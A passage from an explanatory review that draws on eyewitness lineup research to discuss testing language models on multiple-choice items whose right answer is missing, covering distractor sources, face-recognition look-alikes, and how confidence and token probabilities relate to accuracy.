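The strong models might have seen the published examination during training. To check, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it, which they couldn't do from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases. When the question was hidden, it did no better on those items than on others, so there is no sign that memory explains its score. But the test can't rule this out, because GPT-4o, the only comparison model trained before the exam was published, was much weaker.

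Ovcharov also tried to repair the lists by replacing their distractors with right answers to other questions, matched on legal field, answer type and length. These distractors are real law, so they shouldn't look wrong by themselves. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy with the question hidden fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, well below chance. With the question shown, its accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

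He seems to go too far in concluding that the new lists are as exploitable as the old ones because somebody could do the opposite of what the model does. A person who avoided Sonnet's choice and guessed among the other three options would be right 27.7% of the time, barely above chance, although a full ranking of the options might reveal more. Distractors that look sound on their own may be an advantage in an answer-absent test, since the tester deletes the right answer anyway. Sonnet's slightly lower score with the question visible suggests that the new distractors were at least as tempting as the originals.

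Some lists avoid the problem by design. In LEXam, a set of 1,655 questions from Swiss law examinations, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so they contain nothing for a model to recognise. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these when the question was hidden.

If a model often picks the right answer without seeing the question, a test that deletes the right answer may be too easy. The right answer may have been the only option that sounded right, which makes the others easy to reject once it's gone. The model may also have answered the original question correctly just by recognising a plausible sentence, and Kim and Jung's restricted set would count that question as one the model could solve.

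### Random, related and difficult options

Munot compared two kinds of wrong options by giving decision models lists in which "none of the above" was the only right choice. Some lists contained options drawn at random from other examples, and others contained the example's own distractors. In HotpotQA, the task is to pick the passages that support the answer to a question. In ECtHR, it is to pick the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state violated, given the facts of a case. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above".

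| Model | HotpotQA, random passages | HotpotQA, original distractors | ECtHR, original options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 84% | 37% |
| Liquid AI's d1 | 100% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 100% | 79% | 17% |

On a third dataset, which asks which software tools a request needs, the models rejected 93% to 98% of the lists of random options. Across the two datasets with random options, rejection rates ranged from 93% to 100%.

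Only the two HotpotQA columns isolate the effect of the distractors, because the task is the same in both. Replacing random passages with related ones made the models fail on 12% to 21% of lists instead of almost none. *AQUA-Bench* found a similar difference between irrelevant and plausible options for questions about sound recordings. Witnesses in Smith and colleagues' work also rejected lineups more often when the fillers matched poorly.

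The ECtHR lists differ from the others in more than their distractors. Munot didn't have to delete anything from them, because they came from 153 cases in which none of the ten listed articles had been violated. To reject such a list, a model must judge that the facts amount to no violation, even though someone believed there was one and brought the case. The low rates probably reflect the difficulty of that judgment as well as the appeal of the individual options.

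GPT-6 Luna Decisions could also decline by refusing to process a list. In Munot's study, it refused 46% of all lists of random options, with or without "none of the above", and about 4% of the other lists, excluding those made of identical copies. The refusals came without reasons, so they can't simply count as correct rejections. But a tester who left them out of the results could miss much of the model's response to irrelevant options.

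A developer can make the same model look nearly perfect or quite poor by changing where the wrong options come from. Developers who publish a rejection rate therefore need to state that source. For a system that will choose among search results, random wrong options are too easy to reject, because a search tool returns the items that most resemble the query.

### Options that are still right

The closer a wrong option is to the truth, the more likely it is to be defensible once the official answer is removed. In the fetus and embryo example from *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, by Tam and colleagues, "an embryo" is a reasonable choice if the question doesn't specify the stage of development precisely, but the test would still count it as an error.

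Such questions matter most for the best models. If Kim and Jung had kept the 119 doubtful questions among their original 1,237, a model that picked a correct answer in each of those 119 and abstained on all the others would have had an invalid-pick rate of 9.6%. GPT-5's rate on the cleaned set was 11.6%, so without the cleaning, a tester could hardly have told GPT-5's real errors from errors in the test.

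Cleaning may make the test easier, because it discards some of the questions with the most tempting wrong options. When a model does the cleaning, its mistakes also affect which questions remain. Ovcharov found that Haiku's filter tended to lower the scores of models that made the same guesses as Haiku, although the relationship was fairly weak among models that read the options. GPT-4o's screening for Tam and colleagues could have had a similar effect. Testers can limit this by having people with relevant knowledge check each remaining option against the question, and by publishing the results with and without the doubtful items.

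Police don't have this difficulty with fillers. A man who was in prison on the day of the crime, for example, can't have committed it, however much he looks like the culprit.

### One list for two questions

When researchers replace the culprit in a lineup, the replacement may look friendlier or less trustworthy than the culprit, or stand out in some other way. Oriet and Fitzgerald's single-lineup design avoids this problem by changing the crime video instead of the lineup. Half the participants watch a video of one man, and half watch a video of another. All of them then see the same lineup, which includes the first man but not the second. The first man is guilty for one group and innocent for the other, so any difference in the groups' choices must come from the video they watched.

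An AI tester can do the same by asking two questions about one list. Suppose the options are Jane Austen, Charlotte Brontë, Elizabeth Gaskell and Mary Shelley. The list contains the answer to "Who wrote *Persuasion*?" but not the answer to "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", which is George Eliot. If a second list has Eliot in Austen's place, every question and every list appears once with the answer and once without it:

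| | List with Austen | List with Eliot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Persuasion*? | answer present | answer absent |
| Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | answer absent | answer present |

Both lists have four names, whereas deleting the answer would leave one list shorter. A model that rejected lists based only on how they looked would reject each list equally often for both questions. Its d′ would then be zero, which is the correct score for a model that ignores the question.

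Using both lists also guards against a problem that affected Oriet and Fitzgerald's first two experiments. In the second, 27% of people who had seen one man picked the other when he appeared in the lineup, while only 5% made the reverse mistake. How well the fillers matched also differed, so the cause isn't certain, but one face may have been easier to mistake for the other. The researchers dealt with this in the third experiment by having every man play both roles. Eliot may likewise be a more tempting wrong answer about *Persuasion* than Austen is about *Middlemarch*, so a tester needs many pairs of questions.

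In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) made such pairs automatically by searching existing tests for two questions in which each one's right answer closely matched a wrong option in the other. They gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", with a different right answer for each question. A model that used only the options could do no better than chance.

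They made 820 questions this way and tested 12 models on them. The models ranked nearly the same as on the original questions, so skill at guessing from the options wasn't the main reason some models ranked above others. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, and every list contained the right answer. To test how models respond when the right answer is absent, a tester would have to pair each list with a question whose answer is plausible but missing from the list, as in the novelist example.

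### When software finds the suspect

Face-recognition software can produce the situation that Oriet and Fitzgerald warned about. Police give it a picture from a security camera, and it searches a database for the most similar faces. If the culprit isn't in the database, the best match is an innocent person who looks like him. The police may then put that person's photo in a lineup, where the witness is likely to notice the same resemblance.

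In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested how the size of the database searched for a suspect affects witnesses. At the University of Notre Dame, 104 students learned the faces of "culprits" from photographs, then viewed six-photograph lineups one picture at a time. The researchers chose each innocent suspect by searching sets of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 police booking photographs for the closest match to the culprit, leaving out his own pictures. The five fillers for each culprit stayed the same and were the faces ranked 21st to 25th in similarity to him in the set of 5,000.

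| Lineup | Picked the suspect | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54.90% | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

Students picked the look-alike from the largest set more than twice as often as the one from the smallest. In lineups based on the largest set, they picked him 2.4 times as often as the average filler, compared with 1.3 times for the smallest set. Dividing all the picks in the largest-set lineups by six would put his risk of being picked at about 10%, half the actual rate.

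The rates for 500 and 5,000 images were practically the same, so the study doesn't show a steady rise with database size. The higher rate is based on 21 picks in 104 lineups. The researchers tested the largest set only in a second phase, after replacing two of the six culprits, and took it from a later release of the photographs. Some of the difference may therefore come from which faces were used. All the faces were of Black men, and the study used only eight culprits in total.

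Argueta and colleagues have only weak evidence for their further conclusion that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their wrong picks. Average confidence in picks was 5.80 out of 10 for the set of 500, 5.44 for 5,000 and 6.18 for 24,000, and the difference between the smallest and largest sets could be due to chance.

Police databases are far larger. In a Michigan case, investigators searched about 49 million photographs, and an examiner chose the ninth of the 243 candidates the software returned. The man in the photograph, Robert Williams, was innocent. A larger database is more likely to contain a very close look-alike, so the effect on witnesses may well be stronger at that scale, but nobody has measured it.

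Williams is one of nine people who, according to Argueta and colleagues, were wrongfully arrested after a face search and a mistaken lineup pick. Another is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking that happened when she was eight months pregnant. The victim's description of the culprit hadn't mentioned a pregnancy. The lineup used an old driver's licence photograph of Woodruff, although a newer one existed. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

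Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect with face recognition "may not conduct a lineup unless there is other evidence" that he committed the crime. In the Notre Dame figures, witnesses picked a guilty suspect about 2.7 times as often as a look-alike from the largest set. If other evidence makes a suspect 50% likely to be guilty, a pick raises that to about 73%, but if he is only 10% likely to be guilty before the lineup, a pick raises it to just 23%. The witness's choice also adds less than it seems to, because she and the software are responding to the same face.

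### Software that always returns a match

In *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*, Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024) gave Google's FaceNet the witness's task and compared it with 237 people on lineups for six real crimes recorded on video. The people had to rely on memory, while FaceNet could compare each video frame with the lineup photographs. FaceNet's percentages are shares of frames, not of separate crimes.

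| Video | FaceNet, correct | FaceNet, false | People, correct | People, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 43% | 11% | 34% | 15% |
| Unclear | 39% | 15% | 24% | 28% |

FaceNet distinguished guilty from innocent suspects better than people did, but it always returned a closest match, and the researchers gave it no threshold for rejecting a lineup. Picking at random from a culprit-absent lineup of six would select the designated innocent suspect 17% of the time. FaceNet picked him slightly less often because its other matches were fillers, so its low rate of false identifications doesn't show that it could detect the culprit's absence. Because people could choose "not present", the two sets of figures don't measure the same ability to reject.

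Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that searches for someone who isn't in the database may disappear as companies collect nearly everyone's face, but wrong matches could still happen. When they used the best single frame from each video, FaceNet ranked a filler above the culprit for one of the six crimes, even though the culprit was in the lineup.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluates face-recognition software, including on searches for people who are not in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return at least one person with a similarity score at or above a set threshold. A separate measure is how often the software misses people who are in the database. Together the two measures serve the same purpose as false alarms and hits. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases misses. If police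 ask for the closest matches regardless of score, every search returns somebody, so the false positive rate is 100%.

The rate also depends on the size of the database. Suppose the software matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and the comparisons are independent. A search of 24,000 people who don't include the culprit would return a false match about 2.4% of the time. With 49 million people, a false match would be practically certain. Real comparisons aren't independent, and some software adjusts its scores for the size of the database, so these figures are only a rough guide.

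The same applies when a language model chooses from items that a search tool has retrieved. A larger collection probably contains more plausible wrong answers, and the tool puts them at the top of the list. A hospital that tests its coding model on lists drawn from 500 diagnosis codes may therefore underestimate how often the model will accept a wrong code when the lists are drawn from tens of thousands. To make a realistic answer-absent test, staff should remove the right code from the full collection, run the usual search again and give the model the results.

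## When eyewitness confidence tracks accuracy

Police usually ask a witness who picks someone how sure she is. For decades, most psychologists thought her answer revealed little about whether she was right. They measured the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Early results generally fell between 0 and 0.20, and one average across all witnesses was 0.07. Gronlund and colleagues describe a 2001 survey of 64 experts in which at least 70% accepted that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

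Courts took the same view. New Jersey instructed juries that confidence "is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy" (Wixted and Wells, 2017, *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*). But the evidence had already begun to change in 1995, when Siegfried Sporer and colleagues pooled 30 experiments and found a correlation of 0.41 between confidence and accuracy among witnesses who had picked someone. This is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions, but later papers often cited it as proof that the relationship was weak.

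### Why a low correlation can mislead

In 1996, Peter Juslin and colleagues showed that the correlation can be low even when witnesses judge their own accuracy perfectly. Witnesses are perfectly calibrated if those who say they are 60% sure are right 60% of the time, those who say 80% are right 80% of the time, and so on. In that case, the correlation depends only on how the confidence ratings are spread out:

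Correlation = standard deviation of the ratings ÷ √[m(1 − m)]

Here m is the overall share of witnesses who are right. Suppose half of them say they are 60% confident, half say 80%, and all are perfectly calibrated. Then m is 0.7, the standard deviation of their confidence is 0.1, and the correlation is only 0.22. If half had said 10% and half 90%, also with perfect calibration, the correlation would have been 0.80. The second group is no better calibrated than the first, but its correlation is higher because its members differ more in confidence.

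A jury hearing one witness wants to know how often witnesses as confident as she is are right. A correlation between confidence and accuracy can't show this, so researchers began to calculate accuracy separately for each level of confidence.

Gronlund and colleagues' theoretical witnesses, who identified more suspects of both kinds as their criterion became more lenient, show how this works. A witness whose evidence passes even the strict criterion picks with high confidence, and one whose evidence passes only the lenient criterion picks with low confidence. Subtracting the rates for neighbouring criteria gives the identifications made at each level:

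| Confidence | Guilty suspects identified | Innocent suspects identified | Share of identifications that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 9% | 59% |
| Medium | 13% | 4% | 77% |
| High | 37% | 2% | 95% |

The last column assumes that half of all suspects are guilty. (The rates shown are rounded, so calculating the middle row from them gives 76%.) These figures come from a model, but real witnesses have produced similar ones. Wixted and Wells obtained the original data for three of Sporer's 30 experiments, in which the correlations averaged 0.37. The suspect was guilty in 61% of the identifications made with the lowest confidence and 97% of those made with the highest.

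### What Wixted and Wells claimed

Wixted and Wells concluded that a highly confident identification is usually right, but they limited the claim carefully. It covers adults, the first time the police test their memory, and picks of the suspect. The procedure must also be what they call "pristine":

- The lineup contains only one suspect.
- The suspect doesn't stand out.
- The witness hears that the culprit might not be there.
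- The officer who runs the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is.
- The officer records the witness's confidence when she makes the identification.

Fifteen of the reviewed experiments used a confidence scale from 0 to 100. On average, 97.1% of suspect identifications were right when witnesses rated their confidence at 90 or more, compared with 63.7% when they rated it at 20 or less. The high-confidence figure varied little between experiments, from 94.2% to 99.7%, while the low-confidence figure ranged from 37.5% to 83.3%. Guessing would have produced 50%, since about half the lineups contained the culprit.

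These percentages are high partly because they leave out filler picks. Most of the experiments had no designated innocent suspect, so Wixted and Wells estimated how often one would be picked in the usual way, by dividing the wrong picks by the number of people in the lineup. If 80 witnesses correctly pick the culprit from eight-person lineups and another 80 pick someone when he is absent, half the picks are right. But only about 10 of the 80 wrong picks would be of an innocent suspect, so 80 of the 90 suspect identifications, or 89%, are right.

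An experiment by Neil Brewer and Wells (2006) shows how much this matters. They had 1,200 people watch a film and try to identify two men, a thief and a waiter, from separate eight-person lineups. Yilmaz (2024), in *The Psychology of Lineup Rejections in Eyewitness Identification*, prints the number of responses at each level of confidence, which give these shares of right answers:

| Confidence | All picks | Picks of the suspect | Rejections |
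|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26% | 81% | 55% |
| Medium | 34% | 85% | 62% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 69% |

Highly confident witnesses were wrong 40% of the time if filler picks count as mistakes. Police can discard those picks, so the 95% figure is the relevant one for them. The first column is the closer parallel for users of a language model, because they can't discard its wrong answers in the same way.

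Brewer and Wells also varied the lineup instructions, the similarity of the fillers and the share of lineups without the culprit. In all these conditions, witnesses who picked someone were more often right when they were more confident. But they were more overconfident when more of the lineups lacked the culprit, which would make sense if an equally familiar face was then less often the culprit's.

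Police records fit the claim as far as anyone can check. In the Houston lineups, the most confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so 17 filler picks suggest that about three innocent suspects were also picked. About 69 of the 72 suspect identifications (96%) would then be right. This estimate assumes that innocent suspects looked no more like the culprit than the fillers did. Researchers tested 30 of the 348 lineups on mock witnesses and found them fair on average. In Hennepin County, Minnesota, witnesses who didn't already know the suspect made 26 rapid and completely certain picks, and 25 of those were of the suspect.

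### How praise changes what witnesses remember

Jennifer Thompson, a rape victim, looked at a photo lineup for nearly five minutes before she picked Ronald Cotton and told the police, "I think this is the guy." Encouragement from the police made her more certain, and she confidently identified him at his trial in 1985. He spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote that she had been "completely confident" in her first identification.

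Wells tested whether praise could cause such a change. Wells told some witnesses who had picked an innocent person that they had identified the suspect, and told others nothing. The witnesses then said how certain they had been when they chose. Those who had heard the praise remembered being more certain. A later analysis of many such experiments found that praise raised mistaken witnesses' confidence by about one standard deviation. It had less effect on witnesses who were right, so it made mistaken and accurate witnesses harder to tell apart.

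When asked, most witnesses say the praise didn't influence them, but their answers change as much as everyone else's. Questioning a witness can't recover her original confidence once she has learned that she chose the suspect, so the police need to record it before then.

Officers can also influence a witness without meaning to. In a 2001 experiment, Lynn Garrioch and Elizabeth Brimacombe told some lineup administrators that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was never there. Witnesses who picked the person in that position were much more confident than those whose administrator had no such expectation. All the administrators had a script, and none thought they had given any feedback.

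### When the procedure falls short

Confidence is informative when all the conditions that Wixted and Wells list are met, but it may also be informative when some are not. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message* that courts may treat every condition as necessary and tell jurors to ignore confidence whenever the police break a rule. Jurors would then lose some of the best evidence about whether the witness was right.

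In the laptop-theft experiment, 93% of suspect identifications were right whether or not witnesses were warned that the culprit might be absent. The evidence is less clear when the officer running the lineup knows who the suspect is. Mickes and colleagues cite an experiment in which such officers steered witnesses towards the suspect. Witnesses who picked a guilty suspect were as confident as usual, while those who picked an innocent one were less confident, so confidence still helped to separate the two groups. But Garrioch and Brimacombe found that an officer's expectations raised the confidence of mistaken witnesses. A court therefore can't assume that confidence is either worthless or informative when the officer knew who the suspect was.

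Unfair lineups reduce the accuracy of confident identifications more consistently. In the experiment by Colloff, Wade and Strange, about 66% of high-confidence suspect identifications were right when only the suspect had the culprit's distinctive feature, compared with about 86% in fair lineups. When another experiment used a slightly altered photograph of the culprit as the innocent suspect, the figure was about 70%. Accuracy still rose with confidence in the unfair lineups, as Mickes and colleagues point out, but even the most confident witnesses were often wrong. Wixted and Wells could not explain why the figure for fair lineups in the first experiment was only 86%, well below what is usual for such lineups.

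Innocent suspects probably resemble the culprit by chance too rarely to be much of a worry, but the way police find a suspect can make a resemblance more likely. Michael McAlister became a suspect because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help. He also looked strikingly like the actual attacker, and he spent 29 years in prison. Wixted and Wells recommend that when a sketch or camera image leads police to a suspect, the fillers should resemble that image too. Face-recognition searches create the same danger, although the Notre Dame study found only weak evidence that larger databases make witnesses more confident in their mistakes.

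### How far to trust a confident witness

*Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) disputes stronger claims that some researchers have made since. One was that no mistaken witness in a set of 161 DNA exonerations had been highly confident at the start. Brandon Garrett, who had collected the trial records of those cases, found that witnesses in 34 of them (21%) admitted at trial to early uncertainty. In 64 cases (40%), they had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody. In total, 91 of the 161 cases had at least one warning sign, including cases where witnesses said they had never seen the attacker's face. For the other 70, nobody knows how confident the witnesses were at first, because police at the time rarely wrote it down. Only four cases had a recording of the whole identification.

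A witness's confidence may also be inflated before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who sees a suspect's photograph in a newspaper, decides he is the man who punched him, and then confidently picks him from a flawless lineup. The officer would accurately record the clerk's confidence, but that confidence would come partly from the clerk's memory of the photograph.

Some witnesses are also bad at judging their own memories. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people with a poor general ability to recognise faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. That figure is directly comparable to Wixted and Wells's 97% only if filler picks were counted the same way in both. Confidence is less reliable in young children as well.

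Wixted and Wells think a confident witness can be just as trustworthy after a poor view or a long delay. If her memory is weak, few faces will match it strongly, so she will usually be unsure. Several experiments support this. Delays (up to nine months in one study), brief views and the presence of a weapon made witnesses less accurate overall, but hardly changed the accuracy of those who were highly confident. Distance may be an exception. In one study, high-confidence accuracy fell to about 70% for faces first seen from farthest away. But that study showed people one face at a time instead of a lineup, so the effect of distance still needs to be tested with lineups.

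Both sides accept that low confidence at the first lineup is a sign the identification may be wrong, and that confidence in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy. They disagree about how often a confident witness in a real case is right, which laboratory averages cannot settle.

### When few suspects are guilty

Laboratory averages also depend on the share of suspects who are guilty. Wixted and Wells's averages assume that half are. If witnesses use the confidence scale in the same way whatever that share is, the chance that an identified suspect is guilty changes as follows:

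| Share of suspects who are guilty | High-confidence identification | Low-confidence identification |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 64% |
| 35% | 95% | 49% |
| 10% | 79% | 16% |

A statistical model of the Houston lineups estimated that 35% contained the culprit. Wixted and Wells made a similar calculation from a single experiment and got about 90% accuracy for high-confidence identifications at that share, so the middle row may be a little optimistic. The share could be much lower where police put people in lineups on a hunch. In a national survey, more than a third of US investigators said they needed no evidence against someone before putting them in a lineup. In a study of 306 Californian lineups from which witnesses had picked someone, 40% of the suspects had no other evidence against them beforehand.

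The share of innocent defendants can rise again before trial, because guilty people are more likely to plead guilty. Wixted and Wells illustrate this with 10,000 confident identifications, of which 200 are wrong. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial and 97% of the guilty ones accept a plea deal, only 294 guilty people remain to be tried. About 40% of the defendants at trial are innocent, although only 2% of the identifications were wrong. With different assumptions about who faces charges and who accepts a deal, only 4% are innocent. An expert who tells a jury that 97% of such witnesses are right may be describing a group of cases quite different from those that reach trial.

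### Confidence in a rejection

A witness's confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy when they reject a lineup than when they pick someone from it, which limits how much a confident rejection can help to clear an innocent suspect. Yilmaz found this pattern on average across 12 experiments. In Brewer and Wells's data, the odds that an identified suspect was guilty were about four times as high when the witness was highly confident as when confidence was low. For rejections, the odds that the culprit was absent were only 1.8 times as high.

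One reason is that a rejection covers the whole lineup. Suppose a witness is certain that the suspect isn't the culprit but thinks one of the fillers looks a little like him. She may say she is only 60% sure the culprit is absent. The officer can't tell that her doubt is about the filler rather than the suspect.

Yilmaz and her colleagues tried to remove this ambiguity with the reveal procedure. A witness who rejects the lineup is then shown the suspect's photograph alone and says how sure she is that this person is not the culprit. She can't change her decision. In an experiment with 3,346 people, the procedure produced more high-confidence rejections than an ordinary lineup, and those rejections were more often right.

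Brewer and others had suggested that a witness who rejects a lineup averages how well all the faces match her memory, which would weaken the effect of a strong feeling about any one face. To test this, Yilmaz and Wixted fitted models to several sets of lineup data. On balance, the models fit better when confidence in a rejection depended on the best-matching face, as confidence in a pick does. The difference was small in some of the data, so averaging remains possible. Even if witnesses don't average, asking about one face can help, because the best-matching face may be a filler's rather than the suspect's.

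Andrew Smith, Nydia Ayala and Rebecca Ying (2023) point out that researchers leave out fillers when they assess picks, but can't do the same for rejections because they don't know which face matched best. Comparing picks with rejections is fairer if any pick, including a filler, counts as a sign that the culprit is present. In Brewer and Wells's data, high confidence then raises the odds 2.6 times for picks, closer to the 1.8 for rejections but still higher. The way researchers count therefore explains part of the gap.

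Caution seems to explain some of the rest. A witness who picks readily rejects a lineup only when every face matches poorly, so her rejections rest on similar evidence and her confidence can do little to separate the right ones from the wrong ones. A cautious witness also rejects lineups in which somebody looks fairly familiar, so the evidence behind her rejections varies more. Yilmaz and her colleagues used instructions to vary witnesses' caution. In the cautious group, the share of rejections that were right rose from 59% at low confidence to 85% at high confidence. In the other group it rose from 73% to 89%. The difference between these increases could be due to chance, but a second experiment gave firmer support. One group in that experiment had to choose a face and rate it from −100 (certainly not the culprit) to +100 (certainly the culprit). The researchers then varied how high a rating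 had to be to count as a pick, and confidence in rejections was generally more informative when the cut-off was higher.

Smith, Ayala and Ying address this problem with the rule-out procedure. After making her decision, the witness also rates her confidence that each person she didn't pick is not the culprit. Like the reveal procedure, this gives the police a rating of the suspect even if she rejects the lineup. It also avoids showing her whom they suspect, since knowing this could influence her if they test her again. Someone testing an AI model can do the same by asking a model that has rejected every option to rate its confidence that each one is wrong. A high rating for every option but one would show which rejection the model is least confident about.

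The order of the questions may matter. Letting the witness decide first keeps the ordinary decision intact. Some researchers have instead replaced that decision with ratings of every face. Wixted and Wells consider the early results promising, but Yilmaz, Brent Wilson and Wixted later concluded, in the title of their paper, that rating them all "increases information and reduces discriminability".

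Police often disregard lineup rejections. In a 2012 survey, 37% of US agencies said they didn't write a report when a witness failed to identify the suspect. Yilmaz cites 208 exonerations involving mistaken identification that had information about the first lineup. In 190 of them, a witness had rejected a lineup containing the innocent suspect before identifying him.

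## Model confidence when no option is right

Police have to ask a witness how confident she is. A tester can ask a model the same question or estimate its confidence from the way it answers, and the two measures can differ widely for the same reply.

### Ways to measure confidence

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). When the reply is a letter, the tester can rescale the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to one and treat the chosen letter's share as the model's confidence. Decision models such as Jev return such probabilities directly.

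Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage is simpler. The model writes that number as it writes any other text, so the number may not match the token probabilities. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on medical questions whose right answer had been removed. The small model Mistral-7B stated an average confidence of almost 100%, while the answer letters it chose had an average probability of 66%.

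A tester can also estimate confidence by asking the same question many times. If 18 of 20 replies choose B, the agreement is 90%. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that people's confidence may similarly rest on the consistency of the alternatives they consider. But agreement only measures how stable an answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake 20 times scores 100%.

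Finally, the tester can show the model one proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model assigns to "true". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls this P(True). It is the closest of these measures to an absolute judgment, because the model can judge the answer without seeing the other options.

Token probabilities are hard to interpret when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer is C", the next letter is almost certain to be C, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with GPT-4o and two Llama models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence percentages the models stated, and slightly less well calibrated.

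### Why a bad list can produce a high probability

A model turns its scores for the options into probabilities with this formula, where s is an option's score:

Probability of an option = e^s ÷ (sum of e^s over all options)

Here are invented scores for two lists of four options. Option A is right in the first list, and every option is wrong in the second.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
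| Score, A is right | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Probability | 89% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Score, all wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability | 89% | 4% | 4% | 2% |

Every score in the second list is five points lower, but the probabilities are the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. The relative rule for witnesses has the same weakness, since it depends only on how much better the best face matches than the others. Judging option A separately as true or false could distinguish the two lists. If the probability of "true" were 1 ÷ (1 + e^(6 − s)), where s is A's score, A would get 88% in the first list and 5% in the second.

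Adding "none of the above" helps only if the model gives it a high score when the other options are poor. In the second list, a score of 1 for "none of the above" would leave A with 80%, while a score of 6 would reduce A to 5%.

If all four options had similar scores, the formula would give each about 25%, so it doesn't force a model to be confident when every option is wrong. Testers therefore have to measure whether confidence falls when the right answer is missing.

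In requests that needed two software tools, Munot found that the probability Jev gave one right tool depended on whether the other was also listed. With both listed, Jev gave the lower-rated one an average probability of 0.11. When Munot removed the other from the list, that rose to 0.71.

A choice's position in the list also affects the model's confidence. Munot gave models lists of five identical copies of one right choice, so each copy should have received 20% confidence. On the tool lists and on lists of text passages, Liquid AI's d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy 98% of the time. On average, the highest-rated copy led the lowest by 69 to 79 percentage points.

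### Probabilities after the right answer is gone

Munot also measured confidence, here the highest probability in the list, when no choice was right and there was no "none of the above" option:

| Wrong choices | Jev | d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, chosen at random | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Tools, from the dataset | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Passages, chosen at random | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Passages, from the same question | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
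| Legal articles, from the same case | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Even the lowest figure, 0.49, is far above the 0.10 that an even split among ten choices would give. Luna's figures exclude the lists it refused to process.

Jev's confidence may not have fallen at all when the right tool was missing from the list. Its average confidence on those lists was 78% to 80%. When the list included the right tool, Jev chose it about 79% of the time, and its expected calibration error was eight points. Testers calculate this error by sorting answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. Overall confidence can't differ from overall accuracy by more than this error, so Jev's average confidence on lists with the right tool must have been roughly between 71% and 87%.

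Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, proposes that Jev's probabilities hide a third response, "I don't know". He gave Jev true-or-false questions whose exact probabilities he knew. When he assumed that Jev had suppressed an "I don't know" share and estimated its size, the median of a score he calls soft accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.978. The better fit suggests that forcing a split between two options discards useful information, though it doesn't prove that Jev contains a third response.

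Chat models that can also interpret video behave similarly, even when they can choose "none of the above". Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When No Answer Is Correct*, replaced the right answers to questions about videos with that option. In six models, confidence in the chosen option stayed close to its original level, and "none of the above" usually had a probability near zero. The second finding largely follows from the first, because the probabilities sum to one. The models still showed some sign of what they knew, since the odds of choosing "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times as high on questions they had originally answered correctly as on the others.

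In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, the same replacement lowered GPT-4o-mini's token probability for its chosen answer by only about 0.03 on average. The change ranged from a fall of 0.06 in international law to a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics. The prompts asked for written reasoning first, so these probabilities may mostly show how predictable the answer letter was after the written reasoning that led to it. The averages also combine wrong answers with correct choices of "none of the above".

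Models were already reluctant to choose "none of the above" in 2022. That year, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were well calibrated on ordinary questions with lettered options, but pointed out that such questions only require a model to compare the options. When they replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and showing it 20 worked examples didn't help.

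Asking whether one option was true or false worked much better. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It was worse at judging its own answers than options written by people. Without examples, it usually put the probability that its own answer was true close to 50%, whether the answer was right or wrong. It judged its answers best after seeing 20 examples and several of its other attempts at the same question, so some comparison helped even in the true/false format.

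### Calibration when the answer is listed

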